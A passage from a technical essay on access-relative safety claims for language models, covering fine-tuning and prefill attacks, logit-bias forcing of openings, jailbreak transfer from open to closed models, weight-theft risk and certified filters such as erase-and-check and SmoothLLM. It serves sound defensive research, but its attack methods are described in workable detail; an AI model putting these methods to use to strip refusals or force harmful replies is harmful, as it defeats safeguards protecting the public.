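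Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that fine-tuning defences assume the attacker must teach the model harmful behaviour, although a pretrained model already contains much harmful knowledge. They tried simpler, well-known attacks on safeguarded models, using three public collections of harmful requests, and success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

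That wide range suggests that some combinations of defence and attack did much better than others. These collections also measure forbidden outputs, so a success doesn't necessarily mean that the model recovered specialised knowledge about weapons. Still, a developer who tests only against fine-tuning can't claim robustness to a WEIGHTS attacker's other tools.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to compare filtered models with an otherwise similar unfiltered one. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats.

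The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text. This was more than ten times better than defences added after pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The difference from TAR makes sense because removing a refusal gives an attacker access to knowledge the model already has, whereas the attacker must collect the facts missing from a filtered model and teach them to it.

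That budget is large in tokens but small in money. A standard estimate puts the computation for training at 6 operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 · (6.9 × 10⁹) · (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the computation in about nine hours. At $3 an hour, that costs about $26, and an attacker with $5,000 could afford nearly 200 times as much computation. Collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text is probably harder. The result therefore supports a claim about an attacker with a modest computing budget and a large collection of documents, but it does not show what a much longer attack would achieve.

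The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Anyone who claims that a capability is absent must therefore state whether the attacker may give the model documents or web access. Most attackers with the weights can do both.

OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous biology text from the pretraining data and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cuts had reduced the model's biology abilities, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, a closed model trained without those cuts, after removing o4-mini's refusals. The two models performed about equally on both general and biology tests. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Halving a dataset may leave most of its facts in place, because important facts tend to appear more than once,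 and the two models may have differed in other ways that affected the scores.

### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

The same OpenAI study describes a WEIGHTS attacker in unusual detail. The researchers imagined a technically skilled group that had good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and computing time worth perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but could not afford to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI then played this attacker using its own best training methods, an approach it called malicious fine-tuning.

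For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it questions from public and internal datasets. They also had another model, o3, insert errors into real laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have given the best possible safety score without showing what the model knew.

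The altered model was weaker at practical work, and it still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than a version of o3 without refusals on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, with browsing.

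The same approach achieved little in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time poorly, had trouble with tools and gave up too early. In five simulated networks, every model OpenAI tested scored zero unless it received hints.

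Retrying would help an attacker somewhat. OpenAI estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would raise the success rate on the professional set to 75%. An attacker who searches source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention. The budget in a WEIGHTS claim has to separate these cases, because an attack on somebody else's computer can be detected even if the attacker queries the model privately.

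OpenAI's team was probably stronger than most groups that would attempt such an attack, so its failures are informative. But it was only one team, and the study lists several things it didn't do. Its training data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, its tools were fairly simple, and it didn't restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered from pretraining. The measured scores are therefore a lower bound on what a WEIGHTS attacker can reach, and estimating the upper bound requires judgement.

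The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but left DeepSeek's and other developers' models as they were. Those models' worst-case abilities are likely higher than the study shows, so releasing gpt-oss probably added less risk than the scores suggest.

Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 still has it and can apply methods that didn't exist then. This weakens any permanent claim about its maximum ability. In cybersecurity, though, an attacker would have little reason to use gpt-oss, because newer open-weight models are much more capable.

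### Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed hacking data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on October 23, 2026. By November 5, anyone could download the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on post-training, the stages after pretraining.

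Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training increased. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the rise to security material in the data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed both but kept general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open model.

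| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard. In this one, the filtering doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed about a sixth of the gain from the new training, which added 47.7 percentage points to K3's score with the filtering and would have added 57.2 without it.

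An attacker could make up the difference with a few more attempts. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, a success rate of 81% in three attempts would mean a failure rate of 0.19^(1/3), or about 57%, per attempt. Five attempts would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain from two more attempts is probably smaller. Even so, an attacker with the weights can make extra attempts and pay only for the computing time.

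The 81% is what somebody gets by downloading K3.1 Pro and running it unchanged. A WEIGHTS attacker can also train the model, so for that attacker 81% is a lower limit. Setting an upper limit would require a test in which a capable team fine-tunes the released weights on security data and reports the cost of reaching 90.5% or more. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test.

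The attacker could probably recover much of the difference, because the missing material concerned a skill closely tied to ordinary programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Descriptions of software flaws and practice challenges are also easy to find online, unlike much of the specialist text that matters for biological weapons. The main obstacle is the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, an attacker would need about 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the model, and more to train it. That rules out most individuals but not a criminal group with money to rent computers, and a single group could publish the altered model for everyone else.

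According to Maier, Moonshot doesn't want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. In terms of the security game, Moonshot sets the baseline G at what attackers can get from those closed models. This has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, because the closed models have filters in both cases.

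In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models performed about equally and that neither completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that a successful run cost about $42 and that Kimi refused no tasks. AISI used Kimi as released, through an API, so its result is also a lower limit on what someone who can fine-tune the model could achieve.

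About five months after Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that performed comparably on these tests and needed no jailbreak. The data removal may have kept K3.1 Pro from doing even better, but it didn't bring the model below the level that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer without safeguards.

The earlier Kimi model is a poor basis for judging how much had changed. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated K3's hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave its estimate a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models. The comparison with K3's 33.3% therefore depends mainly on Moonshot's internal test.

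AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in offensive cybersecurity, and says the gap has broadly held since. A developer who relies on filters to keep a hacking capability from the public can use that estimate to judge roughly how long this will work. After that, the filters may still stop every TEXT attacker, but an attacker can get a similar capability from another developer's open-weight model.

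## Which kinds of access contain which others

For a bare model, TEXT is the weakest of the five kinds of access and WEIGHTS is the strongest, but the three in between don't form a ranking. An attacker with PREFILL can do things that an attacker with PROBS can't, and the reverse is also true. A developer therefore can't always test the strongest access that customers have and treat everyone else as covered, because there may be no single strongest kind.

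One kind of access contains another if an attacker who has the first can do whatever the second allows, using a stated amount of extra resources. Researchers have built such orders for cryptographic protocols. In *From Dolev-Yao to Strong Adaptive Corruption*, Basin and Cremers (2009) defined attackers by their separate abilities, such as revealing part of a participant's internal state during a run, and related these attackers to one another. They added the attackers to an existing analysis tool and found new attacks. No published order seems to cover TEXT, PREFILL, PROBS, TUNE and WEIGHTS. The order below is derived from the game's definitions, except where a source is named.

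### Extra access never hurts the best attacker

Fix the system version, the budget and the harm predicate, and write Adv*(A) for the highest advantage that any attacker with access set A can reach. If access set B has all the oracles in A, and perhaps more, then

Adv*(A) ≤ Adv*(B).

To prove this, we can run the best attacker for A in the game with B. It ignores the extra oracles, so it makes the same calls, receives the same answers, uses the same budget and wins equally often. The baseline is also the same, because it is the success rate of someone with no access to the system. At least one attacker with B therefore reaches Adv*(A), and others may do better. Salem and colleagues use the same argument, with no loss of advantage, between privacy games whose attackers have the same goal.

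Adding kinds of access can't hurt the best attacker, a property called monotonicity. A bound for TEXT and PREFILL together therefore also holds for TEXT alone, and an attack using only TEXT refutes the same bound for every larger set that includes TEXT. A larger budget can't hurt the best attacker either, but monotonicity doesn't determine whether a million queries with TEXT are more useful to an attacker than ten with PREFILL.

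These comparisons hold only if everything else in the game stays the same. Salem and colleagues found, for example, that a model can resist membership inference and still be open to reconstruction, in which the attacker recovers a whole training record. Recovering a record seems harder than recognising one, but their reconstruction attacker knows every other record in the training data and their membership attacker doesn't. When they gave both attackers the same knowledge, resistance to membership inference did imply resistance to reconstruction.

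In the game of Villa and colleagues, an attacker with permission to replace the training data has to submit some, so it can imitate an attacker without that permission only by submitting ordinary data from the same source. The predicate ψ, which excludes trivial wins, depends on how the data changed. If ψ counted every replacement as tampering, the extra permission could turn a win into a loss, so monotonicity holds only if ψ accepts harmless replacements.

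### When the measured rate falls

An attack that uses more access can have a lower measured success rate than one that uses less. In the 2026 stress test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an attack that needed only TEXT succeeded on 100% of requests, while one that also used PREFILL succeeded on 99.6%. Each figure measures a single attack, so it is only a lower bound on what the best attacker with that access could achieve. An attacker with PREFILL could also have used the TEXT attack, which succeeded on every request.

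Published tables would be easier to compare if testers entered, for each access set, the highest rate anyone has measured under that set or any set it contains. The system, requests, budget and harm predicate would have to match. The PREFILL entry for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would then be 100%. Without this change, a reader might conclude that prefilling makes the model slightly safer.

Human testers can also do worse with more access. A team with 100 hours and only TEXT will spend all of them on prompts, while the same team with TUNE might spend 80 hours on fine-tuning jobs that produce nothing useful. Monotonicity concerns the best use of the access, which a particular team may not find.

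### Estimating probabilities by sampling

Monotonicity applies to two access sets only when one includes all the oracles of the other. Comparing PREFILL with PROBS instead requires a simulation, which is a proof that one kind of access can imitate another.

An attacker with PREFILL can estimate next-token probabilities without seeing any. The attacker fixes a conversation and an opening, asks for one more token, and repeats the request n times. The share of replies in which a token appears is an estimate of its probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the estimate is within η of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

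n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence means η is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which requires n to be about 18,400 samples. If each one-token reply costs a tenth of a cent, the estimate costs about $18, while an attacker with PROBS gets a more exact answer from a single query. Estimating the probabilities of all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary at once, to the same accuracy, requires about 76,000 samples, because the same samples can be used to estimate every token's probability.

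TEXT is enough for the first token of a reply, since the attacker has no opening to supply. PREFILL matters for later positions. If a five-token opening comes up once in 10,000 replies, a TEXT attacker needs about 184 million replies to see what follows it 18,400 times.

The method fails for very rare tokens. A token with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in 18,400 samples, so the estimate will be zero. That is within 0.01 of the true probability, but it is useless as a score to optimize. Measuring such a probability to within 10% of its value takes about 384 million samples.

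*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) has a published version of this simulation. A learner who can sample the next token after any chosen prefix can estimate logits to within ε, with a number of queries on the order of

e^(2λ) · |Σ| · log(|Σ|/δ) / ε².

Here |Σ| is the vocabulary size and λ limits how large the logits can be. If every logit lies between −λ and λ, the least likely token has a probability of at least e^(−2λ)/|Σ|, and the formula largely reflects how long it takes for that token to appear. With λ at 10 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the first two factors alone come to about 5 × 10¹³. The simulation is efficient in the theoretical sense when λ is small, but it is impractical at these values.

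The same paper points out that some services let customers change the temperature, and raising it makes rare tokens easier to see. A token that is a million times less likely than another at temperature 1 is only a thousand times less likely at temperature 2, and the attacker can square the measured ratio to recover the original. The benefit is smaller in practice because a higher temperature also makes thousands of other unlikely tokens more common. A claim about PREFILL should still state whether the attacker controls the temperature.

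*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) defines oracles that closely match these kinds of access. A prefix sampler returns one token drawn after any prefix, as PREFILL does. A prefix logit oracle returns the log probabilities of all next tokens after any prefix, which amounts to PREFILL combined with a complete form of PROBS. The logit oracle contains the sampler, since anyone who knows the probabilities can use them to sample a token. The paper calls the sampler a natural model of closed commercial systems, though it no longer fits every provider because Anthropic's newer models reject prefills.

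### Controlling the decoding step by step

Reading probabilities doesn't let attackers choose tokens, but some interfaces also let them change the logits. Whether this gives them PREFILL access depends on when the changes apply.

An attacker who can set a new logit bias before every token can imitate a prefill almost perfectly. To force an opening of k tokens, the attacker adds 100 to the logit of the first token, lets the model sample it, moves the bias to the second token, and so on. After k steps the attacker removes the bias, and the model continues from the same distribution it would have used after a prefill. If the wanted token's logit is never more than 50 below the highest one, each of the other 100,000 tokens is at least e⁵⁰ times less likely than the wanted token, and the chance of sampling a wrong token is below 10^(−16) per step.

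A fixed logit bias applies to the whole reply, so it generally can't do this. If the attacker adds 100 to the logits of two tokens, the reply will consist of those two tokens repeated in an order the attacker doesn't control. A smaller bias sometimes works for a single token. If the token is 5 logits behind the most likely token at the start of the reply and 40 behind everywhere else, a bias of 15 makes it very likely to come first and leaves it extremely rare afterwards. Few tokens fit this pattern, and an attacker with a fixed bias gets much less control than one with PREFILL.

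### Models that are safe under one access and unsafe under another

One example is enough to show a separation, and it can be artificial. Suppose a model accepts only the numbers 1 to 100 as requests. Requests 1 to 50 are harmless, and the model answers them. For requests 51 to 100, its first token is "yes" with probability 10^(−12) and "no" otherwise. After "no" it writes a refusal, and after "yes" it writes the harmful answer in full.

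A TEXT attacker with a million queries wins with probability at most one in a million, but an attacker with PREFILL wins on the first query by writing "yes". The model is useful on ordinary requests, but its safety depends entirely on one token. The prefill experiments on Llama-2 and Qwen3 suggest that some real models are close to being this dependent on one token.

PROBS doesn't help an attacker against the toy model, because it lets them read the probability of "yes" but not change it. PROBS therefore does not contain PREFILL.

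Another toy example shows that PREFILL does not contain PROBS. Suppose a model holds a secret eight-digit PIN and answers every message with "yes" or "no", whatever opening the attacker supplies. The probability of "yes" is 0.5 plus the PIN divided by 10¹⁶. A service that reports probabilities to 16 decimal places reveals the PIN in one query. An attacker who can only sample has to detect a deviation from 0.5 smaller than 10^(−8), and would learn almost nothing about it from a billion samples. The extraction of OpenAI's final-layer matrices by Carlini and colleagues is a similar real attack, since it relied on exact log probabilities.

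Learning theory offers evidence that choosing how a text begins can also reduce the computation needed to learn a model. A hidden Markov model is a simple text generator that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol from each. According to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), the main obstacle to learning one from random samples is that it can encode noisy parities. Solving a noisy parity means working out which bits of a string add up to a given answer when some of the answers are wrong, and theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) avoids this kind of difficulty by letting the learner choose the start of a sequence and sample what follows. Given exact conditional probabilities, an efficient algorithm can learn any hidden Markov model.

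These results only loosely resemble the gaps between TEXT, PREFILL and PROBS. The learner with random samples cannot choose its inputs, unlike a TEXT attacker, who chooses every prompt. Their goals also differ, since the learner is meant to copy the model and the attacker to get one forbidden answer out of it.

### The order for a bare model

The table shows which other kinds of access an attacker with each kind can imitate on the same bare model. Every attacker in the table can also send prompts to the original model and read the replies.

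| Attacker has | TEXT | PREFILL | PROBS | TUNE | WEIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEXT | Yes | No | Likely first tokens, roughly | No | No |
| PREFILL | Yes | Yes | Likely tokens, roughly | No | No |
| PROBS | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| TUNE | Yes | No | Likely first tokens, roughly | Yes | No |
| WEIGHTS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means the imitation is impossible in general, though it may work on particular models. The bottom row assumes the attacker has the hardware to run and train the model and knows how the provider's fine-tuning works.

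The entries for TUNE depend on the provider. If the provider rejects every dataset, TUNE gives the attacker nothing beyond TEXT, and both toy models stay safe. But a model might refuse after every possible opening and reveal nothing useful in its probabilities, yet stop refusing after training on a hundred examples. TUNE would break that model even though PREFILL and PROBS together would not.

The remaining entries in the WEIGHTS column follow by a shortcut that Bellare and colleagues used for encryption. They drew notions of security as points, with arrows from each notion to those it implies, and proved only a few separations directly. The rest followed because any further arrow would have completed a path they had already ruled out. Here, WEIGHTS contains PREFILL. If PROBS contained WEIGHTS, it would also contain PREFILL, which the first toy model rules out. TEXT and TUNE don't contain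 WEIGHTS for the same reason, and the PIN example shows that PREFILL doesn't either.

PREFILL, PROBS and TUNE therefore each contain TEXT and are contained in WEIGHTS, but none of the three contains another. A developer who has tested one of them knows little about the other two, and a service that offers all three needs tests in which the attacker can combine them. For instance, an attacker might use PROBS to choose which openings to prefill.

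Two systems may also be impossible to rank. *Measuring Protocol Strength with Security Goals*, by Rowe, Guttman and Liskov, counts one system as at least as secure as another only if every attack that succeeds against it also succeeds against the other. The paper notes that two systems can seldom be ranked this way, because each usually blocks some attack that the other lets through. Suppose model X resists prefills but loses its refusals after a little fine-tuning, while model Y keeps its refusals after fine-tuning but gives in to prefills. A single robustness score has to rank one above the other, and it will mislead customers of any service that exposes only the higher-ranked model's weakness. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, but its argument applies to other systems too.

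### Weights without the safeguarded system

WEIGHTS contains every other kind of access in the table only because the table leaves out filters, system prompts and account rules. None of these is in the model's parameters, so a thief who copies the parameters learns nothing directly about a filter or an operator's system prompt.

Suppose a shop's assistant has a secret discount code in its system prompt, and the attacker wins by learning the code. An attacker who has only the weights must guess it, while one with TEXT access to the shop's assistant can ask for it in many ways and may get it. TEXT is more useful than WEIGHTS for this goal, so neither contains the other once the claim concerns a safeguarded system. The attacker in this game knows how the safeguards work, but the code stays secret because it acts as a key.

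Whether a private copy of the weights is enough for an attack depends on the harm predicate. An attacker who wants forbidden instructions can get them from the copy, and the missing filters make this easier. But an attacker who wants an airline's booking agent to issue a free ticket has to get past the airline's own system, and can use the weights only to practise.

An attacker on a safeguarded system might have the main model's parameters but not the filter's, or the reverse if the operator built the filter from a public model. A claim about such a system should therefore list WEIGHTS separately for each model in it.

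### Attacks prepared on a similar model

Many attackers have TEXT access to a closed model and WEIGHTS access to an open one that resembles it. They can prepare an attack privately on the open model and send only the finished attack to the closed one. *NeuroStrike* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that preparing attacks on similar open-weight models raised the average success rate against five closed models from 3.5% to 63.7%.

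This doesn't break the order, because the two kinds of access concern different systems. If anyone can download the similar model, a TEXT claim about the closed one already covers this attacker, because it allows any outside computation within the budget. A test in which nobody used such a model may have missed the best TEXT attack. If the similar model is not public, for example because it is a stolen earlier version, the attacker has extra access, which must be stated in the claim.

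Query limits give little protection against an attacker who can prepare prompts on an open model. If each prompt that breaks the open model has an independent 5% chance of breaking the closed one, an attacker who tries 60 of them has about a 95% chance of at least one success. If each prompt had a 1 in 10,000 chance instead, the attacker would need about 30,000 queries to reach the same 95%, and an operator is far more likely to notice that many.

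A developer can also weaken its own safety claim about a model without changing that model. If a company sells a large closed model and later publishes a small one trained with the same data and refusal examples, attackers can practice on the small model before attacking the large one. A bound measured before the release may no longer hold, which is another reason to put a date on an access-relative claim.

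### Adding up the risk across kinds of access

Attackers don't always keep the access they start with. A customer of a chat service has TEXT, but if someone steals the weights and posts them online, the same customer has WEIGHTS. A bound for TEXT doesn't cover that possibility. An overall figure has to weigh each bound by the chance that the attacker ends up with that access:

Pr[win] ≤ Σ Pr(attacker ends up with access set A) · ε_A.

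Here ε_A is the bound for access set A, and the sum covers every set the attacker might end up with, each counted once.

Suppose the attacker has a 2% chance of getting stolen weights within a year and is certain to succeed with them. Without the weights, the chance of success is 1%. The total is

0.02 · 1 + 0.98 · 0.01 = 0.0298,

or 2.98%, about two thirds of it from theft. The developer can use the same formula to compare improvements.

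| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98% |
| Halve the success rate without the weights | 2.49% |
| Reduce that success rate to zero | 2.00% |
| Halve the chance of theft | 1.99% |

Perfect refusals and filters would reduce the risk here no more than halving the chance of theft would. A developer who reports only the 1% would leave out the larger part of the risk.

The total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If thefts are independent and each gives only one attacker a private copy, about 30 of 1,000 such attackers succeed in a typical year. If a single theft puts the weights online for everyone, about 10 succeed in 98 years out of 100, and all 1,000 succeed in the other two. The average is 29.8 in both cases, but most people would consider the public leak much worse.

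The example simplifies by assuming that an attacker who steals the weights always succeeds. The American research organisation RAND argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that misuse is easy once an attacker has the weights, and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. For the largest models, the hardware is a serious obstacle. If only half of those who got the weights could use them, and the other half still had a 1% chance of succeeding without them, the total in the example would fall to 1.99%.

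### RAND's security levels for model weights

The RAND study is an obvious place to look for an estimate of the chance of theft. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorts attacking operations into five categories by capacity and defines a security level to match each one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
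|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers only, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
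| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

Unlike the kinds of access to a model, RAND's categories form a ladder, because each is defined to include the capacities of those below it. RAND acknowledges that this compresses funding, skill, staff and existing access into a single scale. At SL3, a disgruntled employee and a foreign crime syndicate share a category although defending against them takes partly different measures, so RAND includes the measures for both in the benchmark. Testers can likewise require a system to withstand all three of PREFILL, PROBS and TUNE to pass the middle level.

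The study also lists 38 ways to attack, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. It scores how feasible each one is for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These scores can't be used directly as the probability of theft in the formula, because they describe one operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain.

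The number of operations matters as much as the chance that each succeeds. If five independent operations each have a 0.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. With ten operations at 2% each, it is about 18%, and the overall risk in the example above would be about 19%.

Two items on RAND's list, model extraction and model distillation, start from ordinary use of the model. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model on the replies of the old one. The chance of theft therefore depends partly on the interface. A provider that offers PROBS, or puts no limit on queries, makes both easier, and RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes a cap on queries from the same credentials. The two-part formula also leaves out the theft of know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, deals with this kind of theft and notes that some know-how can leak through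 a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Someone with that know-how and enough computing power could train a similar model and prepare attacks on it.

The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but not about states. Some considered the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Opinions that far apart could support either a 0.1% chance of theft in the example, which gives a total risk of 1.1%, or a 50% chance, which gives 50.5%.

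Outsiders also can't easily tell which level a company has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate because the information isn't public. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements.

RAND's scores are more than two years old and probably underestimate weaker attackers today. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay on reaching the top level, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen adversaries with few resources. Someone who counted as an amateur in 2024 may belong in a higher category today if they use a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

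Given this much uncertainty, a developer would do better to publish a bound for each access set and let readers apply their own estimate of the chance of theft. A single total would mix measurements of the model's refusals with a guess about theft, and readers couldn't separate the two.

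## What can be proved for or against a safeguard

A theorem can cover every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas a test covers only the attacks tried. Researchers have proved several theorems about safeguards for language models, some showing that a defence works and others that no defence of a certain type can. Most sound broader in summary than in their formal statements, which depend heavily on what the attacker may do and which model the theorem is about.

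### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee for a prompt filter called erase-and-check. The attacker disguises a harmful request by appending tokens to it. The filter runs a safety classifier on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any version.

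Suppose d is 3 and the classifier flags "forge a passport" when it appears alone. An attacker finds that adding "lamp seven" gets the request past the classifier. If each word counts as one token, erase-and-check works as follows.

| Tokens erased | Text the classifier reads | Classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | forge a passport lamp seven | Harmless |
| 1 | forge a passport lamp | Harmless |
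| 2 | forge a passport | Harmful, so block the prompt |

The proof is that erasing the two extra words always restores the original request, so no choice of those words can help the attacker. With four extra words, erasing three would leave "forge a passport" followed by one extra word, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

In general, for requests P from some collection and any suffix s of at most d tokens,

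E[erase-and-check(P + s)] ≥ E[classifier(P)],

where both functions return 1 for "harmful" and E is the average over the collection. A developer can measure the right-hand side on plain requests, without running a single attack. With Llama 2 as the classifier, Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, they measured 100% on 120 requests. By the rule of three, no misses in 120 means, with 95% confidence, that the classifier misses at most about 2.5% of similar requests.

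This attacker needs only TEXT to send the prompt, but the guarantee holds even if the attacker also has the classifier's weights and unlimited computing power, because the inequality holds for every suffix. Without erase-and-check, an attack that used the gradients of the DistilBERT classifier reduced the classifier's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

However, the guarantee assumes the attacker can use all this knowledge only to add at most d tokens after the original request, which has to stay word for word. A paraphrase or translation counts as a new request, which is covered only if the classifier flags it with nothing added. An attacker with PREFILL could move part of the request into the start of the reply, which a prompt filter may not read. The guarantee is also weaker if the classifier's answers are random. If it flags a request 92% of the time, the theorem alone doesn't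 rule out a 92% chance that at least one of 30 submissions gets through.

Kumar and colleagues extended the method to attackers who insert one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, or scatter single tokens through it. The number of versions to check then grows quickly. The counts for a 100-token prompt are as follows.

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
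| Up to 20 tokens in one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

In the reported tests, guarding against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on a data-centre GPU, even with DistilBERT. Each extra check could also block a harmless prompt. If each check independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap, and both classifiers still passed at least 97% of harmless prompts when guarding against 20 appended tokens.

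Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of the attacks tested and took under 0.03 seconds. But the original request may not be among the versions checked, so this faster method has no guarantee.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that works because the gibberish suffixes found by automated attacks are fragile. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge decides which replies are jailbroken, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

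The guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. This turns a question about a language model into one about counting. If α is the probability that at least k of the changed characters fall in the suffix, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

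For example, take a prompt of 60 characters, of which the last 20 are the suffix, and change six characters in each copy. If k is 2, then α is about 66%, ignoring the small chance that a random replacement matches the old character. With ten copies, the defence succeeds about 92% of the time. (The formula for α printed in the paper appears to contain a slip, because its probabilities don't add up to 1. The 66% comes from the standard count.)

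The theorem applies to a particular suffix, not to every suffix an attacker could find. If an attacker finds one that still works after any six changes, α is zero in this example and the defence always fails. Jailbreaks in ordinary language pose the same problem, because a few typing errors seldom change the meaning of a story or a false claim of authority. The definition of k-unstable also keeps the harmful request fixed, while SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt. Because the defence includes the judge, the theorem covers only outputs that its judge classifies as jailbreaks.

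*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the guarantee with the same assumption and adds a version for changes to a block of neighbouring characters. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the success rate of both gibberish and ordinary-language attacks falls exponentially as more characters change, without dropping suddenly to zero. It therefore uses a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. If ε is 10% in the example above, the defence's guaranteed success rate falls from 92% to about 82%.

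This guarantee is more believable, but somebody has to estimate ε from known attacks, so it doesn't cover a new attack that tolerates more changes. SmoothLLM also takes more computation than erase-and-check for suffixes, because every copy goes through the full language model. Ten copies take roughly ten times the computation of one, and the damaged prompts make ordinary answers somewhat worse.

### Drawing out rare behaviour with a long prompt

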